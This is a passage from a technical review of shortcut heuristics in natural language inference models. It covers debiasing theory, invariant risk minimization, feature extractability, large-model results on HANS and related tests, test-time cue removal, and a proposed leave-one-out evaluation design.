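With a core reliability of 0.85, the debiased model answers correctly despite a misleading negation cue that debiasing did not target, because the core's weight of 1.73 exceeds the cue's 1.39. With a reliability of 0.78, the core is too weak to outweigh the cue. Pairs on which only negation misleads go from right (a margin of 1.99) to wrong (−0.12), because overlap no longer offsets the misleading negation. The lowest margin across all pairs rises from −2.23 to −0.12, but it is still negative, so the answer there is still wrong.

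Before debiasing, the model mislabels a pair only if the overlap and negation heuristics both mislead. A test of either heuristic would miss this failure if the other gave the correct label on the test pairs.

The example also reproduces part of the planted-cue results. If overlap and negation are independent of the label and of each other in the test data, the model's prediction matches the label suggested by negation 75% of the time before debiasing. After debiasing, this rises to 100% with the weaker core but falls to 50% with the stronger one. Ravichander and colleagues found an increase even on a task that BERT had mastered, which the logistic version of the model does not predict.

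Neutralising overlap only partly would do less harm than neutralising it fully. If training randomises overlap in half of the pairs, its reliability falls to about 0.70 and its log-odds to 0.83. With the weaker core, pairs on which only negation misleads then keep a positive margin of 0.71, while pairs on which both mislead are still misclassified, with a margin of −0.95. Incomplete debiasing may be one reason countering overlap in MNLI had only small effects on accuracy where hypothesis cues mislead.

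An edit that changes the meaning but keeps the old label makes the core look less reliable than it is. With a core reliability of 0.85 and the negation cue still in place, the model can tolerate such mistakes in at most about 7% of the edits, since (0.85 − 0.80) / (2 × 0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.07. Neutralising negation as well raises the limit to 50%.

### What the model leaves out

The favourable result with the stronger core depends on the two labels being equally common. If only a third of the pairs were entailments, the model would also learn a bias of ln 2, or 0.69, towards non-entailment. Entailed pairs with misleading negation would then have a margin of 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.34, so the model would misclassify them.

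Each heuristic must also point to one of the labels in every example and be equally reliable whichever label it points to. NLI cues are less symmetrical. For example, full overlap is stronger evidence for entailment than a single missing word is against it. The 0.892 figure therefore describes only pairs with full overlap. The 0.80 for negation is arbitrary.

The heuristics in MNLI are not independent either. Many pairs on which the overlap heuristic fails also have a negation only in the premise. BERT could learn to rely on overlap except in such pairs, which a linear model cannot do.

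### Tests on images and one NLI experiment

Alavi tested the theorems on simulated data and on networks that classify images. In one test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added marks, such as a coloured border or a patch in the corner. Each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. Neutralising four of the marks lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where the only misleading marks were among the other four. These pictures formed 15 groups, one for each combination of misleading marks. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 groups and rose in none.

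This directly tests hidden heuristics and shows the opposite of transfer. However, the core was very weak. Even with all eight marks neutralised, the network classified only about 73% of the pictures correctly.

Losses were much smaller in a test with photographs of birds, where a pretrained network could use both the background and a watermark as cues. Neutralising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and neutralising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

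The paper's one NLI experiment tests the theorems less directly. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs following twelve instructions, such as adding a negation or increasing word overlap, with the aim of keeping each label correct. Training BERT on all twelve kinds of rewrite raised its HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Overlap was one of the targets, so the experiment does not test a hidden heuristic. A product of experts aimed specifically at overlap reached 69.8%.

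One variant added the kinds of rewrite gradually, and in every run it started by making hypotheses longer. HANS accuracy first fell to 56.6%, then rose to 62.3% as the variant added other kinds. Alavi interprets the initial drop as the side effect that the theory predicts. But lengthening hypotheses also appeared to change the correct label more often than any of the other eleven kinds of rewrite, so wrong labels could have caused the drop instead.

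Alavi also tried to discover heuristics automatically by comparing pairs that BERT found hard with pairs it labelled confidently. The procedure confirmed differences in style and the word "because", but never overlap or negation. It counted words in each sentence separately, so it could not measure how many words two sentences share.

### Why labelled data cannot identify the core

The margin rule requires knowing which feature is the core, but the labelled training data cannot identify it. Suppose each sentence pair has two features, what the sentences mean and how many words they share. Meaning might determine the label while word overlap only tends to agree with the label, or the roles might be reversed. Both accounts can predict exactly the same training data, including the same number of exceptions to each feature.

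The accounts differ on test pairs where the two features conflict. Any answer to such a pair is correct on one account and wrong on the other, so a classifier's accuracies on these pairs under the two accounts always add to 100%. A model that scores 90% if meaning is the core feature would score 10% if overlap were. Alavi proves this for one core feature and one heuristic, for any classifier, linear or not.

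More data from the same source would not help identify the heuristic, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how reliable each feature is in that source. Even a feature that is perfectly reliable in training can be spurious. In SNLI, for example, the phrase "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. People recognise overlap as the heuristic because they know what the sentences mean and what entailment is.

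Training therefore needs information beyond the labels. Edits to examples can provide it if someone knows that they don't change the correct label. A researcher can also mark the groups of examples on which a known heuristic fails. Data from several environments, such as different collection procedures, can help too if a heuristic's reliability varies between them and the core's does not.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes using a language model's written answers, because a label gives little evidence of how the model reached it. Researchers ask the model the same question in several contexts, such as with different personas or in different languages, then ask it what the answers have in common. They can also fine-tune the model on the result. This could help if the shared content reflects a sound inference, but the model might also repeat the same mistake in every context.

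### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features that support the same predictions in every environment. The usual version minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ(∂*R*ₑ/∂*w*)²] at *w* = 1

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all of the model's logits. If changing *w* slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the model is overconfident or underconfident there, and the training objective adds a penalty. λ controls the size of the penalty.

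Suppose a model uses only a heuristic that is 70% reliable in one environment and 90% reliable in another of the same size. Ordinary training sets the model's log-odds to match the average reliability of 80%, which gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The best value would be 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. If the model's output is multiplied by a scale factor, the derivatives of the two environments' losses with respect to that factor, at a value of 1, are about 0.14 and −0.14. These cancel in ordinary training, but IRM squares each one before adding them, so the model incurs a penalty. A model that uses only a core feature with 75% reliability in both environments would incur no such penalty.

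IRM does not penalize a heuristic that is equally reliable in both environments either, so it cannot distinguish that heuristic from the core. Different genres of text may therefore be poor environments for NLI. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues worked almost as well on MNLI's unfamiliar genres as on the familiar ones, which suggests that many of its cues are about equally reliable in both.

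Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on NLI. They first used a toy task in which a one-letter premise entails a hypothesis that starts with the same letter. This rule agreed with the noisy labels only 75% of the time, while an extra letter in the hypothesis agreed with them 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They then planted label tokens in SNLI, and later used the natural cues in SNLI and MNLI. The three settings after the toy task used BERT, with a heuristic that was 70% reliable in one environment and 90% in the other.

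| Heuristic | Test examples | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter in the toy task | Letter always wrong | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Planted token in SNLI | Token right 80% of the time | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| | Token always wrong | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Hypothesis cues in SNLI | Cues right | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| | Cues wrong | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Overlap in MNLI (F1) | Overlap right | 96.7 | 95.4 |
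| | Overlap wrong | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The margin rule predicts the toy result for ordinary training, since the extra letter's log-odds of 1.73 exceed the real rule's 1.10. IRM solved the toy task completely but helped much less elsewhere. BERT trained on SNLI without planted tokens scored 88.9% on the pairs with wrong tokens, so IRM recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. For natural overlap, IRM's gain of 1.5 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

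These tests also targeted known heuristics. Dranker and colleagues created the environments for the natural cues by using a bias-only model to find pairs on which the heuristic was right or wrong, then mixing them in different proportions. The model trained with IRM against the overlap heuristic did worse on HANS than a model trained the ordinary way. IRM had improved accuracy on entailed pairs with little overlap but slightly lowered it on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the kind HANS tests. The model trained with IRM against the hypothesis cue did no better than the ordinary one on SNLI pairs with edited premises.

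IRM worked better when the heuristic was strong and common, and the training set was large. With less data, some runs ended close to chance even on the training examples. The formula allows this in principle, because a model that gives every label the same score has no penalty, although its ordinary loss is high.

Earlier theoretical work found similar limits. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss the intended feature even on very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that a nonlinear classifier can very nearly satisfy the IRM objective while relying on unstable features for most test inputs.

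A newer study is more favourable. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on classifying book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created a shortcut by inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that depended on a hidden cause of the label, or selecting examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label. The shortcut's reliability varied between two training environments and reversed in the test data.

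IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked. The gains generally grew as the two environments became more different. When the environments were identical, IRM had no information it could use to detect the shortcut.

The method also helped with a natural association between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, it raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% when the association was reversed. It helped less when Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews as cues to whether the review was positive. A weak penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A stronger one made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

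These results do not contradict those on NLI. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear output layer, whereas Dranker and colleagues adjusted all of BERT. A linear layer can satisfy the penalty in fewer unintended ways. In several settings, the newer experiments also used label noise to weaken the real signal, which made ordinary training rely more on the shortcut and left more room for improvement. Each experiment varied the reliability of the shortcut it tested, so none shows whether IRM would remove a hidden heuristic whose reliability is constant.

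### Features that are easier to extract

In the logistic version of Alavi's model, only a feature's reliability matters. A feature with twice the numerical size gets half the weight, so its contribution stays the same. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that, in practice, it also matters how easily a model can extract the feature from its representations.

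Extractability was measured with minimum description length, so a feature that is easy to extract needs few bits. The core feature's relative extractability is the number of bits for the heuristic divided by the number for the core feature. A value near 1 means the two are about equally easy to extract, and a value near 0 means the core feature is much harder.

Lovering and colleagues first used the toy task from their earlier study, in which the number 2 is the heuristic. When the core feature was whether the number 1 was present, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the training data.

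They then fine-tuned BERT, T5 and other models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a heuristic. In one, the verb had to agree with its subject, but every grammatical sentence in the initial training data also had a singular noun just before the verb. Across these experiments, models needed fewer counterexamples to adopt the correct rule when it was easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that language models trained with rewards instead of labels also favor features that are easier to extract.

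After training on the 405 inverted pairs of Min and colleagues, BERT rejected every subject-object swap in HANS but few of the non-entailed passives. Overlap was equally reliable in training for both constructions, but BERT may extract the relevant grammar more easily for swaps, which may help explain the difference. The surface rule about the first noun could also explain it.

Ease of extraction also affects how we should interpret the core's reliability. If the meaning of the sentences fits the label in 95% of MNLI pairs, its log-odds are 2.94, well above the 2.11 for overlap. The margin rule would then predict that ordinary BERT resists overlap when no other heuristic misleads it, yet BERT fails on most of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. The core in the formula is better understood as the part of the meaning that the model can extract, which may predict the label much less reliably than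 a careful reader would.

Alavi also analyses training data without exceptions, where the core and the remaining heuristics are always right. These features are then equally reliable, and with long training each contributes in proportion to the square of its numerical size. If the core contributes 1 and two heuristics contribute 0.8 each, the model is right when only one heuristic misleads (1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1) but wrong when both do (1 − 1.6 = −0.6). Heuristics that are together more prominent in the input can therefore outweigh a perfectly reliable core.

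Numerical size only roughly reflects how easy a feature is to extract, but the image experiments suggest that ease of extraction matters too. When Alavi neutralised the cues while retraining only a network's last layer, accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The pretrained network already represented the birds well. In a version of the cats and dogs experiment with four added marks and a network trained from scratch, retraining only the last layer on the same shortcut-free data gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The rest of that network had never learned to represent the animals, which is why retraining the last layer was not enough.

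## Large language models and heuristics they may already have met

If a model resists a heuristic more easily when it can extract the meaning of the sentences, larger models with more pretraining should do better even against heuristics that nobody has targeted. They often do better against the word-overlap heuristic. But the reason is harder to establish than for BERT, because pretraining on much of the public web may already have exposed a model to the heuristic, the test and the papers that explain both.

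### Model size and pretraining

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned ten models of different sizes on MNLI without debiasing and tested them on HANS. Their main results average the accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. This average still sets a minimum for accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, because accuracy on the entailed pairs can't exceed 100%. A model that averages 82%, for example, must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right.

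| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, average | HANS, minimum on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80% | 52% | 4% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84% | 69% | 38% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84% | 69% | 38% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 88% | 78% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90% | 82% | 64% |

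All of these models had the same few counterexamples to learn from, so the larger ones made better use of them. But size is only part of the explanation. Going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium barely helped, while ALBERT-base, which reuses parameters across its layers, matched BERT-base with a tenth as many parameters. RoBERTa-base did as well as BERT-large with about a third as many.

BERT-base's score on HANS also depended on the training software. It averaged 69% with the team's own training program and 54% with a standard library's. That difference is larger than most gains from debiasing, so comparing a large model with a single published BERT score can be misleading.

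A model that has learned the exceptions may still favour entailment when it is unsure. Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in MNLI pairs on which BERT had low confidence. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on contradictions. A simple overlap rule would predict fewer entailments, because the corrupted sentences share fewer intact words. The team suggests that the corruption hid the subtler signs of non-entailment, and that BERT then relied on whatever overlap remained.

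### Learning from examples in the prompt

A large language model can also do NLI without fine-tuning, through in-context learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the pair to judge, and the model's parameters stay the same. This avoids training on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, but the model could still infer a heuristic from the examples or have learned one during pretraining.

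In 2022, the developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, ran a test similar to the experiments with withheld subcases. They took the prompt examples from the HANS training pairs but excluded the subcase of the pair being tested. With two examples, the model scored 70.2%. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than chance.

Adding more examples to the prompt raised accuracy substantially when the developers allowed examples from the tested subcase, but tended to lower it when they excluded that subcase. The version with the most pretraining could benefit from extra examples even then. Examples in a prompt therefore share some of the limits of counterexamples in training data, and work best on the constructions they contain.

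The next table shows the model's average accuracy over the five subcases in each category. The prompts had 32 examples, and the developers shifted the predictions to offset the model's preference for one label.

| Heuristic | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

On the lexical overlap pairs, the model now rejected too many correct hypotheses. It accepted only 46% of inferences such as "The artist admired the manager" from "The artist admired the professors and the manager". It did better on passives, scoring 95% on the non-entailed ones and 75% on the entailed ones. BERT had scored 0% on whichever kind of passive McCoy and colleagues withheld.

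In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) used eight MNLI pairs as prompt examples, so the prompts contained nothing designed to counter word overlap. They tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting by adding, before each example's answer, a written analysis of the grammatical roles of words in the two sentences.

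The table shows eight of the models. The first four score columns are for prompts without the analysis, and the last two are for prompts with it.

| Model | Entailed | Lexical overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed | Entailed, with analysis | Not entailed, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 86% | 76% | 85% | 99% | 2% |
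| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 98% | 86% | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 99% | 50% | 61% | 100% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 97% | 58% |
| PaLM | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 78% | 36% | 3% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% | 98% | 51% |
| CodeLlama | 89% | 96% | 56% | 55% | 68% | 79% |

Most of these models did well on pairs testing the lexical overlap heuristic, where BERT mostly failed, but many still wrongly labelled a hypothesis as entailed when it was an unbroken run of words from the premise. GPT-4 got about half of those pairs wrong. Results on a single test of "word overlap" would therefore depend heavily on which pairs it contained.

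Size doesn't explain the differences between these models either. The two versions of GPT-3.5 are probably about the same size, but the earlier one did much better on non-entailed pairs and worse on entailed ones. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on demonstrations of many tasks, got 3% of the constituent pairs right, compared with PaLM's 27%. If those demonstrations included ordinary NLI data, they could have strengthened the heuristic.

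Chain-of-thought prompting often made models rely more on the heuristics. GPT-3's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 82% to 2%, and six of the eight models in the table lost accuracy on these pairs. In one example from the paper, the model's written analysis assigns "advised" and "was advised" to the wrong sentences, and its final answer, "Yes", is wrong. But the experiment tested only one handwritten style of grammatical analysis, so it is weak evidence about later models that developers trained to reason before answering.

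### Fine-tuning large models on NLI data

Fine-tuning on an NLI dataset can make a large model less reliable on other datasets. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on eleven out-of-distribution sets. They compared these autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, with encoders such as DeBERTa, which read a complete input and output a label.

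The team called a test set challenging if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The six challenging sets include WANLI and three rounds of ANLI, a collection designed to be difficult for models. The five standard sets include both halves of MNLI.

| Model | Training | SNLI | Challenging sets | Standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
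| Command R | 10,000 pairs | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt examples only | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| | 10,000 pairs | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Prompt examples only | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| | 10,000 pairs | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

The fine-tuned autoregressive models beat DeBERTa-large by 11 to 17 points on the challenging sets, despite having less than 2% as many training pairs. On the standard sets, their advantage was at most 3 points, and GPT-4o-mini's was only 0.1. The encoders were pretrained on far less text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating text one token at a time.

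Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI but lowered it on the challenging sets, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. The models could have lost accuracy because they learned SNLI's heuristics, or because they learned its labelling habits, which may not match those of the other datasets. The team also chose the challenging sets by GPT-4o-mini's fine-tuned score, which may exaggerate that model's loss.

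Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 15% of the 10,000 pairs with an equal number of other examples. They didn't use out-of-distribution data to choose settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Replacement examples | Challenging sets | Standard sets |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI pairs on which the model was most uncertain | +1.45 | +0.65 |
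| SNLI pairs with three hypotheses joined together | +1.15 | −0.70 |
| SNLI pairs that the model rated as difficult | +0.84 | +0.29 |
| SNLI pairs that the model got wrong | −0.23 | −1.01 |
| Short, simple pairs written by the model | −0.81 | +3.66 |
| Long, complex pairs written by the model | +1.25 | +2.61 |

Pairs the model got wrong were probably less useful because many had doubtful labels. The team disagreed with the label on 54% of those it checked, compared with 24% of the uncertain pairs and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

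These averages combine very different results on individual test sets. Most of the gain from uncertain pairs came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.7%. The other five challenging sets gained only about 0.25 points on average. For the short generated pairs, half of the gain on the standard sets came from the science questions in SciTail, while accuracy on implied entailments fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. The long generated pairs also raised Gemini's accuracy on both groups of tests, but lowered Command R's on the challenging sets by 1.2 points.

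None of these replacements targeted a named heuristic, so the gains could include some transfer to hidden heuristics. The tests can't confirm this, because each combines many kinds of difficulty.

### Changing words but not the inference

Another test changes the words while leaving the familiar heuristics intact. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) replaces a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences of an SNLI pair. For example, "Two dogs and a boy swim" and "Only one boy swims" could become "Two dogs and a girl swim" and "Only one girl swims". The label, the grammar and the amount of word overlap stay the same. Language models propose the replacements, and automatic filters remove those less probable in context than the original word.

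The team tested 13 fine-tuned models, from BERT to GPT-2 and OPT, on variants of 2,222 SNLI pairs. Ordinary accuracy on the variants was at most 1.4 points lower than on the original pairs. The paper's reported drop of 4 to 20% comes from a stricter measure, which counts a pair as solved only if the model labels enough of its 20 variants correctly. Scores fell by 4 to 9 points when 18 of the 20 had to be correct, and by up to about 20 points at stricter thresholds.

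This measure penalises even occasional errors. BERT-base labelled 88.9% of the variants correctly, and its errors clustered in particular problems. It passed 84.7% of the problems at the 18-of-20 threshold, but would have passed only about 61% if its errors had fallen at random. The team judged 91 of a final sample of 100 variants to be good, and at the strictest thresholds one flawed variant can make a model fail the whole problem.

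MERGE can reveal when a model depends on particular words, but not when it depends on word overlap or sentence length, because replacing a word leaves those cues in place. When models got a variant right after getting the original pair wrong, the new word was usually much more common in SNLI's training data than the word it replaced. Zgreabăn and colleagues suggest that word frequency affected the predictions. They did not test prompted models.

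### Recent tests of known heuristics

Researchers still use HANS, mostly for small models. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary BERT scored 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 1.4% on the subsequence pairs and 5.3% on the constituent pairs. Recent small models can also do poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. Strengthening the parts of the model that handle certain long-distance grammatical relations raised this to 54.9%, still close to chance.

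Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tried adding a written description of the task to the training objective. They write one statement of the intended rule and another of a misleading alternative, then minimise

*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss on the correct answer. *L*₊ is the loss when the prompt includes the intended rule, and *L*₋ is the loss when it includes the misleading one. Training therefore makes the correct answer more likely after the intended rule and less likely after the misleading one. λ and γ control how strongly the rules affect training. At test time, the prompt includes neither rule.

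A toy task shows why this can help. Every training example fits two rules, "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second", so the labels alone can't identify the intended rule, as in Alavi's analysis. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of test examples and the second on 34.7%. It followed the first rule 96.3% of the time with statements favouring the first number, and the second rule every time with statements favouring the second number.

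Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some cases included an early suggestion that added no clinical evidence but was right 70% of the time in training. On test cases with a misleading suggestion, the method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%. The model still got more than half of these cases wrong, compared with about a third without the suggestion. The method needs someone to describe a misleading rule, so it targets a known heuristic.

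### Public tests and unknown training data

When BERT is fine-tuned on MNLI, researchers can count the labelled examples that support or contradict a heuristic. They usually can't do this for the full training data of a commercial language model. HANS and its templates have been public since 2019, and many papers quote its sentences and explain the correct answers. A model may have seen thousands of counterexamples to the word-overlap heuristic in pretraining, even if its fine-tuning data and prompt contain none.

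A model could have memorised individual sentence pairs, learned the thirty templates, or learned the general rule that shared words don't imply entailment. McCoy and colleagues raised BERT's score to almost 100% by training it on the same templates, and a high score from a model with unknown training data might have the same cause.

There is little direct evidence of such exposure. Mueller and colleagues report that Bard, a chatbot outside their experiments, generated a statement that it had seen HANS. This is weak evidence because language models often give unreliable answers about their own training data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models they used may have been trained on some of the test sets, which could explain part of those models' advantage over encoders.

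When a model may have seen a test in training, a high score is harder to interpret than a low one. GPT-4 got half of the subsequence pairs wrong, so if it had seen HANS, the exposure did not remove the heuristic. But if a newer model scored 100%, researchers would not know whether it could also resist a heuristic that nobody had written about.

New tests, such as the pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built on recent text, protect against memorised answers but not against heuristics a model has already met. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew test built entirely from native Hebrew sources instead of translated English benchmarks. These sources are five existing datasets for question answering, summarisation and paraphrasing, so a model may already have seen the text, though not necessarily as NLI pairs. Rule-based edits turned 40% of the originally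 entailed hypotheses into contradictions, and such edits can introduce new cues.

### Heuristics that come from pretraining

HANS can't detect attestation bias, where a model judges a hypothesis by facts it has memorised, because a model can't use general knowledge to tell whether a hypothesis about an unnamed person, such as "The actor danced", is true.

Syllogisms are a closer test, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion. "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" imply that penguins can fly. A model should classify the argument as valid even though the conclusion is false.

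*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers of 14 models with the validity of each argument and the believability of its conclusion. On average, 81.7% of the answers matched validity and 56.2% matched believability. Six models scored above 95% on validity. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B matched validity 47.9 percentage points more often than they matched believability, so whether a conclusion was believable had little effect on these models' answers.

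The weaker models may have relied on believability. Answers from Llama 3.2 3B matched believability 14.5 points more often than validity, and those from the 1B version did so by 8.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B's answers matched validity more often, but only by 3.5 points, a far narrower margin than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B had. As with word overlap, larger models aren't always more resistant.

These results are encouraging for the best models, but syllogisms are a standard textbook exercise, often with deliberately false conclusions. The pretraining data may have contained both the heuristic and many counterexamples to it. A model that judges syllogisms correctly regardless of whether their conclusions are believable might still rely on believability when a longer premise makes the inference less obvious.

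### Removing a heuristic at test time

Most users of a commercial model can't change its training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, instead edit each test example so that a known cue takes every possible value, then average the model's predictions:

*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ *M*(*x*ₛ)

*x*ₛ is the text with the cue set to value *s*, *M*(*x*ₛ) is the model's probability for one of two labels, and *w*ₛ is the weight given to that version. The weights add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on the cue in the original text, and the edits change nothing else that matters, the final prediction doesn't depend on the cue either.

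Suppose a model classifies biographies as attorney or paralegal, and in its training data 95% of the attorneys were women and 95% of the paralegals were men. The job details in a new biography favour attorney by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the biography describes a woman, the model multiplies these odds by 19, which raises the probability of attorney to 98.7%, and if it describes a man, the model divides them by 19, which lowers the probability to 17.4%.

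Equal weights give an average of 58%, which favours the right label whichever gender appeared in the original text but is less confident than it should be. The best weights are the shares of women and men among training biographies with the same job details, here 77% and 23%, which give exactly 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights always rank examples in the same order as the best weights. They also estimate the best weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text, and use equal weights when this estimate appears unreliable in their checks.

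They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on these biographies and on grading maths solutions, where the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The test data reversed the association the fine-tuned models had learned. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Training | Unedited text | Method with automatic choice of weights |
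|---|---|---|---|
| Maths grading | Fine-tuned on text and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 |
| | No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 |
| Occupation | Fine-tuned on text and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| | No fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 |

The maths result without fine-tuning is another example of a heuristic from earlier training. The models had learned nothing from the experiment's data, but they followed the user's opinion so closely that their ranking was far worse than chance when that opinion was usually wrong.

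The method requires someone to name the cue and list its possible values. Matton and colleagues did not test it on NLI, where many cues would be hard to edit. Removing "not" from a hypothesis, for example, usually changes its meaning and often the correct label. Reducing word overlap might be easier if an editor could replace shared words with exact synonyms.

A hidden heuristic would stay in every edited copy and still influence the average. The model's parameters don't change, so it can't learn to rely more heavily on that heuristic the way BERT did with the planted cues. But removing a named cue can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one if that cue had been offsetting a hidden one, as in Alavi's model.

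## What a valid test with held-out heuristics requires

The most direct test is to debias a model against some heuristics and test it on another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this with two heuristics. With a longer list, researchers can debias a model against all but one, test it on that one, and repeat until they have held out each heuristic once.

### Leaving one heuristic out

1. **List the heuristics.** Group together any that tend to apply to the same sentence pairs.
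2. **Measure each one in the training data.** Count how often it applies and how often it then gives the right label. Also check that an ordinary model relies on it, because debiasing can't reduce a reliance that doesn't exist.
3. **Counter all but one,** with added data or a changed loss. Then measure the remaining heuristic again in the altered data, since changes aimed at the others may have weakened it by accident.
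4. **Choose all settings,** including the length of training, without looking at results for the held-out heuristic.
5. **Test on the held-out heuristic,** using pairs on which it gives the right label as well as pairs on which it gives the wrong one. Repeat the training with different random seeds.
6. **Rotate,** holding out a different heuristic each time.

The result needs two comparisons, with an ordinary model and with a model debiased against every heuristic on the list. If their accuracies on the held-out test are *A*₀ and *A*₁, and the model under test scores *A*, then

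transfer = (*A* − *A*₀) / (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

A value of 1 means the model does as well as it would if training had targeted the held-out heuristic, and 0 means debiasing gave no benefit. A negative value means debiasing made the model worse on that test.

The product-of-experts results of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give a rough example. Ordinary BERT scored 61.9% on HANS, compared with 60.4% after debiasing against hypothesis cues alone and 68.0% after debiasing against both heuristics. Transfer from hypothesis cues to word overlap was therefore about −0.2, and transfer in the other direction was about 0.3. Neither figure is clearly different from 0, because the underlying changes (−1.5 and +0.4 points) are about the size of the differences between runs.

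### Templates, constructions and whole heuristics

How much a held-out test can show depends on what researchers hold out of training. With HANS, they could withhold a single template, which is one sentence pattern with one label. They could withhold a whole construction, such as full relative clauses ("who the doctor saw"), which would remove all five templates that use it, two non-entailed and three entailed. Or they could withhold every counterexample to a heuristic, whatever its construction.

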